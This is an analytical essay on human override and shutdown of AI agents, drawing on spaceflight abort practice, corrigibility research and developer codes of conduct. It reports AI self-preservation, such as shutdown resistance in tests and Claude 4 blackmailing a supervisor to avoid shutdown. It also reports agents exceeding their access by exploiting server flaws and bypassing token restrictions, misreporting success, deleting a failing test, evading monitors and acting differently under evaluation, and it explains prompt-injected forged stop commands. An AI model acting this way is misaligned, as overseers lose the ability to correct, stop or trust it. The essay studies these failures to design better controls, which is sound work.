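The condition for deferring resembles the earlier inequality for launch aborts, which compared the benefit of asking a person with the harm from delay. But engineers estimate the figures for an abort system before launch, when other people can check them, whereas the robot in the off-switch game estimates them while deciding whether to obey.

A robot with a wrong estimate may act alone when it would do better to defer. Suppose the action has an 80 percent chance of being good and the overseer errs 10 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth 6.8 points and acting alone is worth 4. A robot that puts the overseer's error rate at 40 percent will value deferring at only 3.2 points, so it will act alone. A robot that estimates the overseer's error rate correctly but puts the chance that the action is good at 99 percent will also act alone. Either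 error lowers the expected score by 2.8 points.

The robot's estimate is also least reliable when people most need to correct it. If its goal is wrong, it will tend to count good corrections as human mistakes because they interfere with that goal, so its estimate of the human error rate will rise as people correct it more often. It can also influence the real error rate if people judge its actions by its reports. A corrigible design should therefore not make obedience depend on the machine's own estimate of *e*.

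Always deferring is a disadvantage when the overseer really is poor. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, cites research by Milli and colleagues showing that a machine with a good model of an imperfect person can sometimes serve that person better by not following instructions literally. In the paper's example, a machine that always defers loses 0.8 points per action if the overseer's error rate is 40 percent. But a machine that acts alone because it believes the rate is 40 percent loses 2.8 points per action if the rate is really 10 percent. With these numbers, letting the machine act on such beliefs is an improvement only if they are right more than 78 percent of the time. People could test how often they are right before giving the machine that authority, but its confidence in itself would not be enough to show this.

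### Giving deference priority over the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) builds deference into the agent's goals so that the deference doesn't depend on how good the overseer is. He first proves that no single reward of the usual kind can guarantee all five conditions in every setting where an agent could shut down, tamper with its own reward, or cause disasters that the reward wrongly scores as good.

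His alternative has five separate terms. From most to least important, they reward the agent for waiting for a human decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for failing to wait. If waiting has a weight of 10 and the task a weight of 1, and each is scored from −1 to +1, acting without waiting lowers the agent's score by 20 points, while the task can raise it by at most 2.

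In Nayebi's one-step version of the off-switch game, this agent always waits when it can, however often the human makes mistakes. It would defer even to someone who was wrong half the time, although in the earlier example deferring to that person would be worth 2 points and acting alone would be worth 4. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other, so an obedient agent can do harm and a helpful one can resist control. His guarantee that people benefit on balance requires an overseer who reliably switches the agent off when that is the better choice. The design therefore relies on an alert, well-informed overseer, which the Shuttle and Mir crews could not always be.

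The proofs allow for some error in what the agent has learned, and smaller errors lower the limit on its chance of breaking a safety condition. But Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible. An agent that asks before every action would also be too slow for something like a launch abort. People would have to approve a class of actions in advance, as Apollo crews did when they set their abort switches on the pad.

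Another approach tries to make an agent neutral about how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that explains why this might help. Under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues therefore trained agents to have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. In a simple grid game where agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game last longer, their agents chose between the shorter and longer games at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible in either.

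Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. If the longer game offered 100 coins and the shorter one offered 1, a neutral agent would still often choose the shorter one. He calls this loss a safety tax and argues that researchers should establish how serious shutdown resistance is before accepting it. The objection is strong for tasks where working longer is harmless and useful, but weaker when an agent could gain the extra time by preventing people from stopping it.

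### Goals that an override would frustrate

Spacecraft software can block an override without having any goal. On Carpenter's Mercury flight, an interlock could have stopped a ground command from firing the braking rockets. Engineers could trace the reason to a condition they had written, and if the pilot bypassed the interlock, it would not have looked for another way to block the command. An AI agent that has learned its behaviour through training may be able to look for other ways to block an override.

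In experiments that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Explaining that the models should comply even if this interrupted their task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67 percent. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2 percent.

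Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the instructions had been unclear. When the team told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next task, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that the shutdown was to replace the models with a more capable system. If the models had been protecting themselves, this reason should have made them resist more. The result supports the explanation that they were trying to finish the task and had misunderstood which instruction took priority.

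Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single task in which continuing did no real harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He also argues that an urgent request to stop gives an agent new information, and that an agent that cares about people should conclude from it that continuing may be dangerous. But this is the reasoning of the off-switch game, so it works only if the agent cares about what people want and trusts their judgment enough.

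The experiments are weak evidence that the models wanted to survive, but better evidence that a stop command in ordinary language can fail when it conflicts with a task. The crew commands for Europe's ATV cargo ship had fixed meanings, and a crew member didn't have to explain why HOLD mattered more than docking. Someone stopping an AI agent in an emergency may not have time to find wording that works. Even if an agent ignored only 2 percent of stop commands, it would have about a 64 percent chance of ignoring at least one of 50, assuming the failures were independent.

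### Influence over the people in charge

A faulty computer can mislead a spacecraft's crew, as one did when it caused a false ammonia alarm on the space station, but that computer was not choosing its readings to influence the crew. An AI agent that can predict how people will react could choose what to tell them to avoid being overridden.

Thorstad describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in its original blackmail tests. In follow-up case studies, Anthropic looked at models that protected another model, shaped an evaluation, or steered a human coworker. The behaviour included altering records and hiding a code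 change, which would leave an overseer without the evidence needed to decide whether to override the model.

Some of this happens in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with AI agents that write software. About 2 percent included severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2 percent included severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted a test that it failed to convert. These agents may not have been trying to avoid an override, but a false report can prevent one as effectively as a deliberate plan would.

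An agent that accepts corrections could also gain by influencing them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that such an agent may have an incentive to manipulate people into removing limits on what it can do. An off switch would not protect against this, because the people in charge would believe they had chosen the change themselves.

### Testing without a complete specification

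Engineers can compare spacecraft software with a written specification. Testing can miss faults, as thousands of trials missed the deadlock in Remote Agent, but once the team noticed the deadlock, they could trace its cause in the program. Developers don't write most of a modern AI model's behaviour line by line, so they often have no rule in the program to compare with a specification.

Training can also teach a model something its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments (tasks and settings) it used for one kind of training. In some of them, a model could earn a reward by cheating. To study the effects, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other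 systems and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

Researchers disagree about how well good behaviour in training carries over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar showed that if an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, most of those goals could favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad calls the assumption of equal likelihood implausible, because models learn general ideas and apply them to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake will probably not steal another. He is probably right that resisting shutdown isn't the default in every new situation. But a model that usually applies its training well could still fail in a rare emergency that the training didn't cover.

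Testing a model is harder if it behaves differently because it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects.

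This gap made the models look less safe than they were in real use, which is better than making them look safer. But it also means a test result depends partly on the model's prediction of what the testers want. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), discusses figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of automated audit transcripts, signs inside the model indicated that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse. Without that information, a good test result is a poor basis for predicting whether a model would accept an override in real use.

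### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that acted on real websites and servers in ways that went beyond what people had asked of them. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted. It also got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

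According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Claude filled in a police department's form with an invented tip. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so its report doesn't show how common the behaviour is. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools worked reliably.

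Working around a restriction is closer to getting past an inhibit on a spacecraft than to resisting shutdown. When the models found one route closed, they looked for another instead of stopping and reporting the problem. Spacecraft software that reaches an inhibit normally just fails to carry out the command.

This difference affects how much protection multiple barriers provide. If three barriers to an engine firing each fail once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in a million times. But an agent that searches for a way around them might find one route that avoids all three, and that figure would then greatly overstate the protection. Engineers would need barriers that still work when the system they constrain is looking for weaknesses, which is more like computer security than protection against broken equipment.

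### Exceptions written by people

Spaceflight also has phases in which people cannot override the automation. NASA limits the crew's power to cancel an automatic abort, and IAASS has computers reject some hazardous commands. An AI system might similarly have good reason to refuse an override. If a rocket's software can reject a dangerous command, it may seem inconsistent to require an advanced AI always to obey.

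But people wrote these exceptions in advance. Engineers identified the phase of flight and the danger, and reviewers could challenge their reasoning before launch. The software only checked whether the stated conditions applied. An AI agent that decides during a task that its overseers are too slow or know too little creates an exception that nobody has reviewed. If its goal or its information is wrong, the exception may be wrong for the same reason.

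This doesn't mean that an agent should always stop instantly. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary between them. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown command while controlling heavy machinery. Stopping everything at once could endanger people nearby, but letting the agent first dismantle a half-finished building could keep parts of it running for days. Spacecraft designers face the same problem when they choose a response to suit the situation, such as safe mode for a coasting probe or a controlled landing for a vehicle near the ground.

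People can define a safe way to stop for each of these situations. A crane might lower its load to the ground and then switch off, with a time limit so that "finishing safely" doesn't become an excuse to continue. The agent could warn its overseers that a command would be dangerous, but they would still decide whether to change it after considering the warning, unless they had already approved an exception for that case.

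The objection is stronger for agents that do open-ended work. Engineers know the physics of a rocket's ascent well enough to list its dangerous phases, but they can't foresee everything a general-purpose agent might encounter. In some unforeseen case, obeying a mistaken stop command could kill someone the agent would have saved. Letting the agent refuse would prevent that death, but it would also let an agent with a faulty goal refuse a correction that could save many more people. Until people can reliably tell those cases apart, keeping such agents out of work where stopping is dangerous is better than letting them decide when to obey.

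## Override rules for AI agents compared with spaceflight practice

Companies already use AI agents to change databases, send emails and make purchases, so people sometimes have to stop an agent in the middle of work that is unsafe to leave half done. Three developers have published rules for how their models should behave when this happens, and European Union law includes a duty to let people stop an agent.

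The newest of the developers' documents is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft for the company's own MAI models. It is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Its stated aim is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI", as quoted by Tilo (2026) in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*. Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation on the draft on 14 September 2026 and plans to use a revised version from 2027. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, notes that Microsoft does not yet train its models on the draft, and that the draft does not cover other models that Microsoft uses or hosts.

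The other two developers' documents are Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) and the Model Spec, which OpenAI (2025) revised in October 2025.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the only one of the four with legal force. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, so it would usually not apply to an agent that moves a shop's customer records. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

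### Who may stop an agent

Microsoft's draft forbids its models to resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown. When instructions conflict, it ranks the code first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. Operators are the companies and individuals that build products on the models.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking, called the chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Models should obey developers and users except in set categories, such as requests for help with violence, and may not adopt evading shutdown as a goal. A user can therefore normally stop an agent by telling it to stop.

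Anthropic also puts itself above operators and users, but it does not ask for complete obedience. Claude may object to instructions and refuse to join a project it finds morally abhorrent, even one that Anthropic directs. Claude may not resist oversight by lying, sabotage or escape. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, lists supporting human oversight first among the constitution's core values, ahead of ethics. In terms of the four powers over a launch abort, Claude can decline to start something but cannot veto a stop. This limit is sensible because refusing to start usually leaves things as they were, while resisting a stop prolongs something that people want to end.

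Article 14 requires the companies that build high-risk systems to design each one so that the people assigned to oversee it can disregard, override or reverse its output, and can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

### What an agent may do without asking

Under Microsoft's draft, autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, and an agent with access to a computer system should have as few privileges as possible. Models must also tell people about durable operations before running them, but this is a weaker protection than waiting for approval because an overseer may not read the message in time.

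OpenAI expects an agent to fill in details missing from its instructions while limiting side effects. Its Model Spec also calls for an agreed scope for autonomous work, including a time or condition at which the work ends unless someone authorises more. Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic wants Claude to keep working where it can and to consider pausing just before a destructive action. Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but leaves the details to the company.

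These rules give some weight to whether an action can be undone, but none considers how soon harm would occur, which is NASA's reason for automatic launch aborts. Some agents will need rules that consider both. For example, an agent guarding a company's network might detect an attack that will spread within seconds. It should disconnect an infected computer at once, because disconnecting is quick and easy to reverse. Wiping the computer is permanent and can wait an hour, so the agent should ask first. If an action is both urgent and permanent, people need to approve that kind of action beforehand, as Apollo crews did when they enabled automatic aborts on the launch pad.

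### What an agent must do when stopped

Once one of Microsoft's MAI models reaches its stopping condition, it may not continue or restart without new authorisation. The European spacecraft standard has the same rule for safe mode, which software may enter but only people may end. Microsoft's models also may not hide records of their actions from auditors, and *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that they may not hide their reasoning either. People need those records to decide whether a restart is safe. A model must fail a task that it can finish only by seriously violating the code.

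Anthropic describes one emergency in which Claude should enter a reduced state. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or taken over its training, it should stop helping and become passive, but it still should not resist shutdown. Article 14 requires the stop procedure to bring a system to a halt "in a safe state", but does not define that state.

### The comparison

The table rates these clauses against six spaceflight practices. "Absent" means none of the clauses covers the practice, though a company may still follow it under another policy.

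| Spaceflight practice | Microsoft draft | Anthropic constitution | OpenAI Model Spec | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent set by time to effect and reversibility | Partial: notice before durable operations | Partial: pause before destructive actions | Partial: limits on side effects | Partial: 14(3), oversight matched to risk and autonomy |
| A safe state defined for each phase | Absent: the stopping condition sets when to stop, but no end state | Partial: passive state if someone has taken control of the model | Absent: the agreed scope sets when to stop, but no end state | Partial: 14(4)(e), halt in a safe state, with no phases |
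| A stop path independent of the main system | Partial: separate monitoring and deployment controls | Absent: relies on Claude not resisting | Absent: relies on the model obeying | Partial: 14(4)(e), stop button that need not be independent |
| Two actions to disable a safeguard | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent: 14(5) requires two people only to confirm a biometric match |
| Written exceptions and waivers, independently reviewed | Partial: written priorities and public comment, but no independent reviewer | Partial: written limits on obedience, but no independent reviewer | Partial: written categories for refusal, but no independent reviewer | Partial: 14(5), written exception to the two-person rule, but no case-by-case review |
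| Rehearsed takeover | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial: 14(4)(a) and (b), overseers must be able to understand the system and avoid over-relying on it, but no drills |

The weakness in the third row is the most serious. A stop that works only if the model obeys it depends on the system that may have failed, like a crew override that passes through a crashed computer. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A rule against resisting shutdown gives no protection then, because it relies on the model to follow it.

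Some companies sell or propose stops that do not need the model's cooperation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can halt one request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The product resembles the separate monitor on Europe's ATV cargo ship, which could cut off the main computer. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only for services that check the blocked credentials. Claude has already found ways around restrictions on data that required an access token.

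In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed going further, with AI chips that would not run without valid authorisation. An agent could not get past such a chip by persuasion. But withholding authorisation would also halt any other work on the same chips, and whoever issued the authorisations would gain great power over everyone who used the chips.

The two-action rule in NASA's SWE-134 would be easy to apply to AI agents. For example, an engineer who wanted to switch off an agent's monitoring would have to confirm it in a second system. As on a spacecraft, this would catch slips but not decisions based on mistaken beliefs, so a second person should also have to agree.

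NASA's handling of waivers would be harder to copy. Each of the three companies writes, interprets and amends its own rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi first asks how and when Anthropic will amend the document. Microsoft's consultation lets outsiders comment on a change but not block it, whereas NASA's Technical Authorities can refuse a waiver that a program wants. The Technical Authorities work inside the agency, so a company could set up something similar without waiting for a law. It would need to give its reviewers a separate budget and a route to the board.

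### Stopping in the middle of a task

Stopping an agent abruptly can do more damage than the mistake that prompted the stop. For example, an agent might be moving a million customer records to a new database, deleting each batch from the old one after copying it. If someone stops it after 400,000 records, neither database is complete, and the company's website may fail for many customers.

People can avoid most of this by changing the order of the work. The agent copies everything first, then switches the website to the new database, and deletes the old records last. Each phase now has its own safe state:

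- During copying, the agent stops at once. The old database is still complete and in use.
- During the switch, a separate program completes or reverses it within a fixed time, such as two minutes.
- During deletion, the agent stops at once. The new database is complete and in use.

Only the short middle phase needs special treatment, much as an engine burn does on a flight that is otherwise mostly coasting.

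Payments are riskier to interrupt because the agent may be unable to reverse them. If someone stops an agent after it has paid 120 of 200 suppliers, and the restarted agent has no record of where the first one stopped, it could pay some of them twice. After a stop, the current payment should either complete or fail, no new payment should start, and people should receive a list of what the agent has paid. Giving every payment a unique reference number also lets the bank reject duplicates.

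One objection to letting an agent "finish safely" is that it gives the agent a reason to prolong the work. A time limit helps, but it is safer to give the cleanup to a separate, simple program. Blocking every credential at once would prevent anyone from using them to repair the damage, so this program should keep a narrow permission to complete or reverse the current step. Engineers can test it thoroughly before the agent starts, as ESA did with the ATV's monitor.

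For some tasks, no one will find a safe end state for a long phase. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge of that phase or to split it into smaller steps.

### Supervising thousands of agents

Mission control has many specialists watching one spacecraft. A company may have one person watching hundreds of agents, so it cannot copy that arrangement.

Suppose 1,000 agents each ask for approval twice an hour and a careful review takes three minutes. Reviewing every request would take 100 people working without a break. If agents asked only before actions that are hard to undo, and these made up one in 50 of the original requests, two people could review them. Choosing which actions need consent therefore matters much more than how fast people can review them.

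Software has to monitor the rest, and it will raise many false alarms. If the 1,000 agents take 100,000 actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day. If only one action a day is dangerous, fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. That rate would be terrible for launch aborts, but pausing an agent at a safe point usually delays it by only a few minutes, so the monitor can pause the agent before a person reviews the alarm.

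That person may stop looking carefully. Kim argues in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety* that operators lose critical distance from an AI system with repeated use, as they come to depend on it. In the findings Kim describes, treating the system as human-like sped up this loss but did not change its direction. Microsoft's draft tells designers to avoid excessive human likeness, but following that advice might only slow the loss and would not prevent it.

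Rehearsal is a better remedy. A company can plant harmless test cases among the real alarms and measure how many its reviewers catch. It can also practise stopping agents on a copy of its systems without telling the reviewers when, which surprises them in a way that spaceflight simulators rarely do.

Thousands of copies of one model can also fail together by misreading an instruction in the same way, like identical spacecraft computers running the same faulty program. People then need to stop the whole group at once, as MuleSoft's account-wide setting allows. But some agents may be doing work that others depend on, so the company has to decide beforehand which should stop immediately and which should first hand over to a backup.

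These rules give one person overseeing thousands of agents a few commands that work on all of them, like those ESA gave station crews for the ATV, but not the detailed control that a crew has over its own ship. If a company cannot show that the commands work in time, it should run fewer agents.

### Who holds authority

The developers' rankings settle many conflicts between a user and the company that deploys an agent, but not conflicts with the state. Hennis points out that Microsoft's chain of command governs how models behave and does not change anyone's legal or contractual duties.

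Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what this leaves open. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued over the designation.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic argued that the designation was retaliation for its speech.

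The government has a good case. A military that relies on a model during an operation could lose lives if the developer changed or withdrew it. Voters can also remove a government that misuses a weapon, but not a company. But a developer knows better than most customers where its model is likely to fail, and has a legitimate interest in what it helps people do. If the state can punish a company for stating its limits, other developers will be less willing to state theirs. An AI that obeys whoever is in charge is only as safe as that person's intentions, which is a reason for Anthropic to let Claude refuse some work.

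The litigation is about whether the government could apply the designation, not about who may override AI systems in general. Spaceflight has no exact equivalent. The closest is the launch range, which can destroy a rocket over the crew's objections. But the range acts for the public and can only end the flight, not redirect it. The Pentagon was a customer that wanted to direct the system, so the comparison with the range does not support giving the Pentagon unlimited control over how the system is used.

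It helps to divide override authority into separate powers, as NASA does for launch aborts. Several parties could hold the power to stop an agent, because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm if the agent has a safe end state. Fewer should be able to restart it or widen its permissions. Where a stop would be dangerous, as in a military operation, the parties should agree before deployment on who may stop the agent and how much notice they must give. A contract could let a developer refuse certain uses from the outset but forbid it to change or withdraw the model during an operation, except in response to a fault listed in the contract.

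That would address the government's worry about interference while leaving Anthropic free to decline the work. It would not help if the government insists on a use that the developer refuses to supply at all. Only legislatures and courts can settle that dispute, and it is better for them to do so before the model is in use than during an emergency.

### Forged commands

An agent that obeys every stop command will also obey a fake one. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. thezvi lists prompt injection and false claims of authority among the open problems with Anthropic's constitution. Microsoft's draft gives tool outputs, files, web pages and messages from other AI systems no authority by default, and OpenAI has a similar rule. These rules help, but the model may still mistake a fake command for a real one.

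The answer depends on what the command would do. Let *q* be the chance that a command is genuine, *C* the cost of obeying a forgery, and *D* the cost of ignoring a genuine command. Obeying is better when

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

An agent should need much less proof to obey a command that makes it safer than one that gives it more freedom. Suppose obeying a forged stop command would waste $100 of work, while ignoring a real one would cause $10,000 of damage. The agent should stop if the chance that the command is genuine is more than about 1 percent. For a command to release a payment, the costs may be reversed, with $10,000 lost by obeying a forgery and $100 by delaying a real payment. The agent should then release the payment only if the chance that the command is genuine is above 99 percent.

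Attackers who learn this will send more fake stops, which lowers *q* and could shut down a business for a day. Companies can limit the harm by letting an unverified command trigger only a short pause, while the agent checks with a known person through a separate channel. A longer shutdown would need a verified sender. The agent has to pause in either case, so this protects against nuisance attacks without giving it an excuse to ignore a real overseer.

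The best protection is to keep the most important commands out of the text that the model reads. If an operator cuts off an agent's credentials through a separate control system, the cutoff doesn't depend on the model correctly identifying a genuine order. That system then becomes a target, since anyone who broke into it could stop every agent in the company or prevent people from stopping any of them. It needs its own logins, at least two people to approve changes, and regular tests. Apollo 14's faulty abort switch showed that broken equipment can also send a false command, so these tests should cover false stops as well as failures to stop.
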